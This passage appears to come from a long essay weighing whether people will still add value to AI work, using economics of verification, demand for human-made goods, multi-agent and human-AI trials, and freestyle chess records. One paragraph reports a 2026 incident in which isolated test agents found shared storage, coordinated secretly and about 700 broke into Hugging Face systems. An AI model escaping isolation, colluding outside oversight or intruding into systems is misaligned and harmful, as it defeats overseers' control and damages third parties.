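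Machines might also learn what people want from their choices. This works for many ordinary purchases, but choices can mislead when people don't know what they are choosing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human, and were asked for their favourite. Among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent of the favourites were AI-made. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of respondents named an AI-made favourite that they believed was human work. From these choices alone, a machine would infer that many opponents of AI art want more of it. To find out what they would choose if they knew which pictures were AI-made, it would have to tell them and ask again, or predict their answer.

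Some statements about what people want are decisions, such as votes, and a prediction can't replace them. Even if a machine can predict a person's vote with 99 per cent accuracy, the person still has to cast it. The voter's role is secure as long as others respect the result, but voting is a right and not normally a way to earn a living.

People can also have aims that require them to take part. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology, that human understanding is central to the purpose of science. On this view, a machine that went straight from problem to solution would not have automated science. He expects new jobs in extracting human understanding from machine results. Those jobs may not appear, however, because a machine may turn out to be the best explainer. People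 would still have to understand a proof for themselves, but in reading a machine's explanation they would be more like students than employees.

Machines that communicate faster with each other must still find out what people want, but they need to ask only once, because any machine can pass the answer to all the others. The larger threat is that the machines will not ask at all. They have a reason to find out what people want if people have money to spend or legal rights, or if their builders gave them that goal. The machines Landry describes have no such reason, so human wishes would not matter to them.

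### Checking and taking responsibility

Once people have said what they want, someone has to find out whether the machines have done it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will become the main limit on economic growth. For each task, they compare the cost of automating it with the cost of verifying the result:

cost to automate = D / (K × (A + P))

cost to verify = w × t / S

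D is the difficulty of the task, measured by how much information it takes to get it right. K is compute, and A and P are public and private knowledge. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage and t is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was good. That time can be milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a start-up. S is the expert's experience, which lets them judge the work before the outcome is known.

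Machines take over a task when automating it costs less than paying a person to do it. People can check the work only when checking costs less than the amount worth spending on safety. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, divided as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

| | People can afford to check | People can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper for machines to do | 45 | 35 |
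| Cheaper for people to do | 5 | 15 |

Only the 45 tasks in the top left count as safe and productive to automate. Firms also have an incentive to automate the 35 in the top right, because they keep the savings while others bear much of the risk. The machines may then meet every measurable target and still fail to do what anyone wanted, while using up real resources. More compute moves tasks from the bottom row to the top but doesn't make them easier to check.

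Catalini and colleagues reject Restrepo's conclusion that nobody would miss human work. They argue that "humans will indeed be missed", because without enough human checking the extra output would be partly worthless. The disagreement is about whether checking is just another task, and each conclusion follows largely from its assumption. Restrepo assumes that compute can do any task, which would include checking, whereas Catalini and colleagues assume that only people can provide the verification that counts.

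Their formula doesn't give a strong reason to reserve checking for people. The wait for an outcome, t, is just as long for a machine. Experience favours people who have spent decades in a field, but their model predicts that this advantage will shrink. Experts who correct machines create the data that trains their replacements, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". Beginners lose the routine work that would have made them experts. In the model, new expertise depends on education multiplied by practice (each raised to a power), so education without practice produces none. If practice stopped and 5 per cent of existing expertise were lost each year, half would be gone in about 14 years. Simulated practice could replace some of the practice that beginners lose.

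A shortage of experts can also make them too expensive to hire for checking. Suppose the outcome of a job takes ten hours to become clear. A novice paid $30 an hour can verify it for $300. An expert with five times the experience, paid $100 an hour, can verify it in two hours for $200. If demand for experts doubles their wage, the expert's check costs $400, and the firm may decide not to check at all.

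The best argument for human checkers is that AI systems may all miss the same errors. Suppose an AI system does 1,000 jobs and gets 100 of them wrong. A second copy checks the work and misses 10 of the errors. If a third copy would miss the same 10, using it achieves nothing. A person who misses 30 per cent of errors is a much worse checker, but if those misses are unrelated to the machines' misses, the person will find 7 of the remaining 10. If each error costs $1,000 and the person needs six minutes for each of the 910 jobs the second copy passed, the person's checking is worth about $77 an hour.

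Suppose the firm can also buy an AI system of a different design, which misses 10 per cent of errors too, but not the same ones. It finds 9 of the remaining 10. A person who then checks the work will find 0.7 of an error on average, which makes their time worth less than $8 an hour. So for human checking to stay valuable, people have to keep finding errors that every other available machine or test would miss, not just errors that one AI system misses. Catalini and colleagues are right that copies of one system can give false confidence, but their argument is much weaker when the checks come from machines with different training, physical experiments or formal proofs.

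Evidence from software suggests that people still do much of this work. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing the product and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. In his AI as Normal Technology talk, he estimates that writing the code was only about a third of the job. If so, even instant coding would make the whole job at most 1.5 times faster, by Amdahl's law. He also reports that the accuracy of leading AI agents rose sharply over roughly two years, but their reliability improved by only 5 or 10 percentage points. Reliability includes giving consistent results, detecting wrong answers, and failing in ways people can repair.

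Narayanan compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. The comparison is part of a wider view of AI as a "normal technology", as transformative as the industrial revolution but slow to change the economy because organisations have to be redesigned around it. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power. That precedent is a good reason to expect human jobs to last longer than laboratory results suggest, but it is weak evidence about the next thousand years. Narayanan limits the framework to the period before some break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, and concedes that keeping people ahead may become impossible "in some distant future".

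His case for human control is also partly about what people should choose. He thinks a world where AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if the systems had good values, and he wants policy to prevent it. Such policies could create a lot of human work, even if the people doing it didn't improve the results.

Keeping people responsible for work is easier than keeping them checking it, but responsibility may involve very little labour. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to earn large sums by underwriting AI's work, which means promising to pay if it goes wrong. If a job has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $10,000, and an insurer might charge somewhat more. The insurer needs a good estimate of the risk and enough capital to pay the claim. Machines may produce the estimate, and people can own the capital without working. A law could still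 require a person to sign, but someone who signs off thousands of jobs without understanding them only provides a person to hold responsible.

Faster machines would produce more work to check, which could make a good human checker more valuable, but more work would also be held up while waiting for one. Fast communication between machines doesn't remove the blind spots they share, and copies that exchange their entire working state may make the same mistakes more often. Human checking could be useful even if people held no power, since even a machine indifferent to people would benefit from having its errors found. People would need power, however, to maintain a legal duty to employ human checkers or any system in which the machines answer to people.

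### Goods that people value for their human origin

People consistently say they prefer human work. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it. Experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found a similar bias against art labelled as AI-made. In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

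A preference for human writing may not affect what people will pay to read. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the readers that an AI had written it and let the other half believe that Brown had. Readers who were told about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. But when readers could give up part of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending, the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents. The groups were also willing to do nearly the same amount of typing to read it. Even among the 36.6 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing, the label did not significantly change their offers.

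Conlon and Schwardmann found much the same with computer games. Buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when the games were labelled. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference. They had noticed the labels, since they correctly recalled them for 92.8 per cent of the games.

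These two experiments are better evidence about payment than surveys are, but neither closely resembles buying a novel by a favourite author. The sums were small, and the choices were private, so nobody could impress anyone by supporting human artists. Abel and Johnson's readers had already started the story and may have wanted to know how it ended. The game designers were strangers to the buyers. Music may also be different. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports that listeners enjoy and even prefer AI-generated music, but that their preferences shift once they know its source.

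Sellers also can't easily charge a premium for human work if buyers can't recognise it. In the picture test, respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite, and this held for AI-made favourites as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may take their enjoyment of a picture as a sign that a human made it. If so, people will often mistake good AI art for human work, and anyone selling human-made art will need a trustworthy way to prove its origin.

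Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, makes the most developed economic case that demand for human work will last. He expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", which he described on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services whose value depends partly on a human being involved. When machines make ordinary goods cheap, people become richer in real terms and spend more on services such as education, restaurants and live entertainment. He cites an estimate that such income effects explain over 75 per cent of the historical movement of spending and jobs between sectors. He argues that part of the appeal of these goods and services is having something that others want and can't get, and that producing more goods doesn't satisfy this desire.

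In one of Imas's experiments, people bid for art prints. Human-made prints gained 44 per cent in value when there was only one copy instead of many, while AI-made prints gained 21 per cent. Imas thinks people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller promises. The percentages don't show which kind of print fetched the higher price.

Imas claims only that the labour share will remain substantial, not that it will rise or even hold steady. In a comment on the essay, Trammell doubts even the weaker claim. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and society has become hundreds of times richer since then, yet performers still receive only a tiny share of total spending. Trammell argues that this is because inventors keep creating new things to buy that don't need a performer. Imas replies that the relational sector is much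 broader than performance and includes care, teaching, therapy and hospitality.

That answer supports his case for jobs in general more than for intellectual labour, because much of the work on his list is physical or depends on being present. Teaching and therapy take a lot of thought, but if people mainly value the human presence, a teacher could leave the lesson planning to a machine. When an intellectual product is easy to copy, as a novel is, a few popular authors can supply millions of readers, so strong demand for human novels would not guarantee work for many novelists.

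Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, even in therapy. Suppose a patient would pay $50 more for a human therapist if the results were equal. At the same price, the patient would choose a machine whose results were worth $60 more to them, and a cheaper machine would need less of an advantage. The reply fails when human involvement is part of what the buyer means by the product. A machine can't produce a letter from your sister or a race between people, however much compute it has. How much intellectual work is like this depends on what people in the future care about, and the experiments on stories and games suggest that it may be less than people say.

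Faster communication between machines might lead to better or cheaper alternatives, but it is almost irrelevant to this work because the buyer wants a human author. Such work does need customers with money. If a few owners of AI receive nearly all income, other people's earnings will depend on what those owners like. People without such patrons could still work for one another, like those in Restrepo's zone without AGI, and a preference for human work would give them a reason to do so even when machine versions were cheaper.

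## Experiments on AI teams and on people working with AI

When buyers care only about the result, experiments can test two parts of the claim that AI systems could do intellectual work without people. These are that AI systems able to exchange information quickly do good work together, and that adding a person doesn't improve that work. Researchers have learned a fair amount about teams of AI systems since 2025. There is less evidence about adding people than there seems to be, because most trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, and don't test AI working alone.

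### Teams of agents against a single agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and responding to the results. Developers often give a large job to several agents, which divide the work and send one another messages. If fast communication were enough to make a team work well, these teams should easily outperform a single agent.

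Early AI teams often failed. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined seven software frameworks for building such teams, running models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 on coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks. The teams failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, depending on the system and the benchmark. In more than 1,600 records of runs, Cemri and colleagues found 14 kinds of failure, which fall into three groups. Some teams were badly designed, for example with unclear roles. In others, the agents misunderstood one another or lost track of what the rest had done. Some teams delivered wrong answers because no agent had checked them properly.

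These failure rates are weaker evidence that AI systems coordinate badly than Imas and colleagues take them to be. The systems were tested on different benchmarks, and a failure rate by itself doesn't show whether one agent would have done better on the same tasks. Some of the tasks may have been too hard for the models of the time.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers are merged at the end, workers under a central coordinator, agents that message one another directly, and a hybrid with both a coordinator and direct messages. The researchers ran 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave each the same tools, instructions and total budget of tokens. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the best were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet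 4.5.

| Task | Change compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 81% better with a central coordinator |
| Finding information on the web | 9% better with direct messages, 0.2% better with a coordinator |
| Planning in a game | 39% to 70% worse, depending on the kind of team |

These percentages are relative. If a single agent succeeded on 35 of 100 financial tasks, an 81 per cent improvement would mean that the team succeeded on about 63.

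The results depend mostly on whether the work can be split. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, and neither has to wait for the other. In the planning game, each step depends on the ones before it, so keeping every agent informed took tokens that a single agent could have used to work on the problem.

Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. Once it succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, extra agents tended to make the results worse, though this threshold is only a rough guide. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with collective rewards, reports that an enlarged version of the study, with 260 combinations, again found that teams gain less as the single agent gets stronger. But the enlarged study's statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results, down from 52 per cent in the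 first version.

Google's own summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), nevertheless predicts that smarter models will increase the need for teams. Both can be true if developers keep giving smarter models harder jobs that a single agent again can't do well.

The equal token budget makes this a fair test of efficiency, but a less fair test of what a team could achieve, because each member of a team of five gets only about a fifth of the tokens and the test ignores how soon the team finishes. People with a deadline and money to spend may prefer a team even if it uses more tokens than a single agent for the same work.

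### What agents lose by communicating

An agent working alone keeps everything it has read and tried in one record. Agents in a team have to summarise what they know in messages, and the others act on those summaries. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss of information a "coordination tax". They cite a finding that after ten interactions, the agents' understanding of the situation overlapped by only 34 per cent.

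This is partly a bandwidth problem. Teams might lose much less if models shared their internal states directly, as in the experiments with connected pairs of models. That possibility is the strongest point a defender of the bandwidth argument could draw from the team experiments.

Faster communication between agents would not prevent other losses. When several agents answer a one-off question and vote, their mistakes tend to cancel out, so adding agents helps. But in a long task, each step builds on the mistakes of the one before. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator, which could catch mistakes before passing results on. Much of the benefit therefore came from checking work, which faster communication alone would not provide.

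Sharing more can even do harm. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents working on the same problem share their intermediate reasoning through a common hub. The paper reports promising results on long reasoning tasks, but warns that agents that all read the same prominent notes may stop exploring different ideas and settle on an answer too early. One agent's wrong conclusion can also spread to the whole team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in debates between agents, where pressure to agree can silence a minority that is right. It also cites work in which single agents with the same tools often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

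It is hard to say how common such failures are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies them in detail, but it studies only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Teams that reached the right answer may have had some of the same problems and recovered.

### Larger teams and newer models

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how quickly the returns diminish as a team grows. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter on AI research, Ord found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. That is half as many tokens each, so a team working in parallel could finish in half the time. In general, multiplying the number of agents by n was worth as much as giving a single agent

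n^λ

times as many tokens. Imas and colleagues give Ord's range for λ as 0.48 to 0.68. Ten agents are then worth 3 to 5 times as much work by one agent, and a hundred agents 9 to 23 times as much.

Economists use a similar exponent for human researchers, who also duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. They call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, and Clark notes that teams of agents seem to behave much as human teams do. This counts against the bandwidth argument. If communication speed were the main limit on human teams, agents should have done clearly better, because they exchange text far faster than people. Yet they seem to lose about as much efficiency by working in groups. The comparison is rough, since Ord measured tokens and economists measure things like research output.

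Ord had hoped that λ would be lower, because a lower value would reduce the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

Newer models show the same pattern in larger teams. *Avalon-M1* reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks. Larger teams scored higher, but the gains shrank as teams grew. In the paper's own experiments with organisations of agents, code output grew more slowly than the number of agents, while public messages grew faster. An organisation that keeps growing this way spends more and more of its effort on communication.

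OpenAI has used a far larger team. In September 2026 it announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), the host says the effort used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. That averages 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 a second. One agent writing at that speed would need about a century to produce all 130 billion.

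Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gave the team structure at most 10 per cent of the credit, according to Xu Chao's report of the interview for Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. Brown thought the success came mainly from the underlying model being general and very capable. In Xu's report the figure concerns only this one problem, though Imas and colleagues cite it as if it covered recent breakthroughs in general.

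The 10 per cent figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. OpenAI did not try one agent working alone on the problem, so there is nothing to compare the team with, and Brown says there isn't much good science on teams of this size. Still, Brown's job is to build multi-agent systems, which gives Brown little reason to play down what they contribute.

Working as a team may have made finding the proof much faster, even if it did little to make finding it possible. If Ord's exponent held for 10,000 agents, which is a big extrapolation, a single agent would have needed 83 to 525 times as long to do as well, or between ten months and a little over five years. Brown argues more generally that parallel work can be worthwhile even when it is less efficient, because nobody wants to wait three years for an answer.

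People also did some of the coordinating. *Avalon-M1* reports that OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group of agents received, moved agents between problems, and passed insights from one group to another. Short messages like these could be valuable despite a person's low bandwidth. But without a run in which the agents managed all this themselves, we can't tell whether the researchers saved the project weeks or made no difference.

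Opinions about this kind of work have changed quickly. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), the management scholar Ethan Mollick concludes that he was wrong to expect that people would need to organise teams of agents carefully, much as they build companies, and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". Brown likewise says that agents can divide up the work, check one another and form hierarchies unprompted. But Imas and colleagues also cite Brown as saying that agents in training easily fall into working separately.

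An incident in July 2026 suggests that AI agents can already coordinate on a large scale, though not necessarily on what people want them to do. During cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area, turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure, because the agents had convinced one another of falsehoods about how their work would be graded and did not do their assigned tasks properly. Clark cites it as a case of agents achieving more together than they could separately. Both readings seem right, since the agents worked together effectively but were bad at finding out whether they should.

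### What to compare a mixed team with

In the notation introduced earlier, the claim is about F(M, H) − F(M, 0), which is what people add to machines. A trial that compares doctors who have AI with doctors who don't measures F(M, H) − F(0, H), which is what machines add to people. The two can have opposite signs. If doctors alone get 70 of 100 cases right, an AI system alone gets 90, and doctors using the AI system get 85, then the AI raises the doctors' score by 15, but the doctors lower the AI's score by 5. A test of whether people are still useful therefore has to compare people using AI with AI alone, rather than with people alone.

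*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, used a better test, comparing each combination of a person and an AI with whichever did better alone. On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations. It beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which is why so many studies report that AI helps.

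The average combines two very different results. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The second figure is more relevant here because the claim concerns a future in which machines are better.

The kind of task mattered too. When people had to decide something, such as whether a review was fake or which disease a patient had, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. They did better by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that creative work has parts which each side can do separately. In a typical decision experiment,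 the AI and the person both do the entire task, and the person then chooses between two answers.

That choice is hard to make well. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right and a doctor overrules it in 12 cases. If four of those changes correct a mistake and eight replace a right answer with a wrong one, the pair gets 86 right. If the AI improves to 99, only one mistake is left to correct, and a doctor who corrects it but spoils two right answers still makes the result worse. Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, did not significantly help in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

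These results are somewhat dated, because the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and most of them used systems that made one narrow kind of prediction. The results also depend on the person making the final decision. If the AI system made the final decision and treated the person's view as one more piece of evidence, it could ignore poor advice, which would at worst waste some time.

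### Doctors, radiologists and patients

Medical trials provide some of the clearest comparisons between people working with AI and AI alone. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The typical doctor with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the typical doctor without it 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

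The doctors could have matched the model by copying its answers, but the study tested more than their willingness to do that. The researchers had written a careful prompt for the model, while the doctors used it as they saw fit. Some of the gap therefore reflects skill in asking good questions, which doctors can learn.

A second trial by the same group, published in 2025, looked at decisions about treatment and further tests, where there is often no single right answer. The 92 doctors scored about 6.5 percentage points higher with GPT-4 than without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. The second comparison suggests that the doctors added little, although with a sample this small they could have made the results several points better or worse.

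An experiment with radiologists shows why people working with AI may fail to add what they know. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's predictions and sometimes with the patient's history. The history made the radiologists more accurate, but the predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same image.

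Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. This arrangement still leaves work for people and fits the theory of comparative advantage better than joint work does, but it depends on radiologists being better at some cases. Part of their advantage in this experiment came from the patient's history, which the AI system could not use but a modern language model could read.

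Communication was the obstacle when members of the public used language models to assess medical problems. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what the problem might be and what to do about it. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People who discussed the scenarios with the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people using their usual methods. Users often left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from those the model offered.

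Of the results in these trials, this one comes closest to measuring how much worse AI systems perform when they have to deal with people, and the drop was large. But the users were not there as experts. Real patients also know things about their symptoms that no one has written down, and the models could do without a conversation only because the researchers had already put the facts into a paragraph.

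### Programmers and other professionals

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial with programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Beforehand they expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

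METR began a larger trial with newer tools later in 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now seemed to take about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers had left out of the trial tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI was likely to help most on those tasks. METR therefore decided to change the experiment's design.

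These trials are good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, and that results go out of date within a year. They provide almost no evidence on whether people are still needed, because a developer took part in every task. The results, including the 19 per cent slowdown, are equally consistent with AI agents that could have finished the tasks alone, in which case the developers may have been getting in the way, and with agents that would have failed without the developers.

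A study that Imas and colleagues cite has the same gap. In it, one person with AI produced work as good as that of a two-person team without AI, which suggests that AI can take the place of a colleague. Testing whether AI could also have replaced the remaining person would require a group in which AI worked alone. The computer game experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann had such a group, but did not test what a person could add to the AI's design.

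### What a set task leaves out

In these experiments, people had already done part of the work for the "AI alone" groups. Someone had examined the patient, decided which facts belonged in the description, and chosen a question with an answer that could be scored. Much of the difficulty in ordinary work lies in those steps. Machines may come to do them too, but a trial that starts after those steps are done can't show whether they require people.

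Short trials also miss the effects of long experience with a model. A doctor who sees the outcomes of a thousand cases might learn which mistakes the model typically makes and when to overrule it. Experience could also make people worse at catching mistakes, because those who accept correct answers all day may stop checking, or lose the skill they would need to notice a wrong one.

Most of the trials add AI to a job designed for people. An organisation could instead give each case to several different AI systems and send people only the cases on which the systems disagree. People could then contribute less in total but more per hour, and they would have fewer chances to overrule correct answers.

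Average results can also hide the few people who do improve on an AI system's work. If 45 of 50 doctors add nothing to an AI system and the other five regularly catch serious mistakes, the trial will probably show no significant benefit. Yet those five could be very valuable to a firm, which doesn't have to hire the average participant. Identifying them would require many more cases per doctor. This supports the view that some people will keep contributing, even if most add nothing.

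Better models will change the results in ways that are only partly predictable. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found continues, with each improvement there will be more tasks where human involvement lowers performance, at least when people make the final decision. But stronger AI systems might also ask people better questions and recognise which answers to use. The results for AI teams could change just as much, since most of the detailed comparisons used models that were already old by late 2026.

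The claim is about a person working in a large team of fast agents, but none of these trials compared such a team with the same team working without a person. This experiment would be fairly easy to run. Both teams would get the same compute and the same deadline, and the mixed team would have to brief its adviser within those limits. If the adviser made no difference across many kinds of problem, even with time to learn and with the agents free to ignore the advice, that would be much better evidence for the claim than any measurement of bandwidth.

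## The record of human and machine play in chess and Go

Chess has come closer than any laboratory trial to comparing machines working alone with machines helped by people. From 2005, people using computers competed in tournaments for the same prizes as computers playing alone. The results show roughly how long people could still improve the play of machines that were already better than they were.

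### From rivalry to partnership

Chess programs, usually called engines, overtook the best human players over about eight years. IBM's Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. One short match did not prove that engines were stronger, and in 2002 Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz. By June 2005 there was little doubt that they were. Hydra, a 32-processor machine in Abu Dhabi, was leading Britain's top grandmaster 2.5–0.5 halfway through a six-game match, according to the chess software company ChessBase (2005).

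Kasparov had proposed that people and computers play together, which he called Advanced Chess. In the first such match, held in León, Spain, in June 1998, he and Veselin Topalov each used a computer, and they tied 3–3. Both players had the same kind of help, so the match could not show whether either man with his engine played better than the engine would have alone.

Freestyle chess was a better test because entrants could use any kind of help, and engines could play without a person. Players call a person with an engine a "centaur". The main series, PAL/CSS, had eight online tournaments between 2005 and 2008.

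### The amateurs of 2005

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first PAL/CSS tournament with three ordinary computers. In the final, they beat a grandmaster who had help from computers and another strong player, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Four days earlier, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player in the world. Writers have often retold the story as proof that an average person with an average computer can beat both experts and supercomputers.

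The tournament records confirm the result but not that lesson. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), the amateurs scored 6.5 out of 8 in the main stage, and a 16-processor Hydra playing alone scored 3.5. But human help was clearly not enough by itself, because a second Hydra with 32 processors and human help scored only 4. Its team blamed a new version, which they had installed two days before the event and not fully tested.

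Cramton and Stephen had the ratings of ordinary club players, but they were not average competitors. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games online. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the pair attribute their success to preparing openings carefully and knowing how each engine judged different kinds of position. They won the only decisive game of the final with a pawn advance that Stephen had found in an old correspondence game.

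They had lost their lead two years later, when the ZackS entry finished 54th out of 112 in the sixth tournament, according to *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007).

### How the advantage shrank

Engines did well once people had less time to think. In the second Freestyle tournament, in April 2006, each player had 45 minutes plus five seconds a move. An entry driven by Hydra won, and the engine Rybka, playing unassisted, came third, just behind a team of Rybka and its programmer. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, wrote in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) that the next event would probably allow 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, to give people a more constructive role.

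The longer games did not restore a clear advantage to centaurs, the teams of humans and engines. An engine running on 32 processors won the main stage of the sixth tournament by itself, and five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engine-only entries. About half the field had let their engines play automatically, so engines and centaurs qualified at about the same rate.

Centaurs did better in the final, where everyone knew their opponents in advance. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes how one team led the 32-processor engine into an opening the team had studied, where the engine could not search far enough ahead to find the winning sacrifice. The engine finished sixth. Much of what people contributed at this stage was therefore preparation before the game, when their slowness did not matter.

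The evidence from move quality is mixed. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade freestyle games and games between engines from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they played the move Stockfish rated best, but slightly less than an even share when ranked by smallest errors. The comparison is only a rough measure of what people added, because many of the best engine results came from matches with more thinking time and the freestyle group included engines playing alone.

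The most useful figures come from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, a chess tournament in which 30 entrants all played one another and could choose each round whether to let the engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) counts 96 games between centaurs (people playing with an engine's help) and engines in the first 18 of 29 rounds. The centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59, a score of 55.7 per cent. But they had the white pieces, and so the advantage of moving first, more often than the engines did. Giving both colours equal weight reduces their score to 54.4 per cent. If the two sides had been equally strong, one of them would have had a lead as large as the uncorrected one by chance about one time in fifteen.

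The centaurs' advantage also depended on the opponent. They won four games, lost four and drew 22 against Cryptic, a private engine running on powerful hardware. They won 20 and lost nine against all the other engines. So people could still improve on a typical engine in 2014, but perhaps not on the best one. A centaur team still won the tournament, with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

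Nickel lists several ways people could help, such as deciding how long to analyse a position, comparing engines and choosing between moves that an engine rated equally. They also made operating mistakes and interrupted analysis that an engine would have continued during the opponent's turn. In one game, a player trusted the engines' evaluation of a position as level and missed a winning queen move. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, Stockfish found the move in three minutes, while Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly higher than the alternatives. A player who had known which engine to use, and how long to run it, could have won the game.

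In the last big freestyle event, the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, an engine called Zor came first and the best centaur came third. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by a participant who posts as Ozymandias, gives a draw rate of 89 per cent, which means a few games decided the order. There was little evidence after that, because sponsors had mostly lost interest. Ozymandias (2019) lists only three sponsored tournaments worth mentioning in the decade after 2008. The story from 2005 persisted despite these results, and in 2018 the writer James Bridle was still claiming that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer.

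### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to consider a move, and a game can last more than two years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players use engines, so its games are a good place to look for human contributions that faster games leave no time for.

Draws have become steadily more common in the federation's world championship finals, according to figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

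| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
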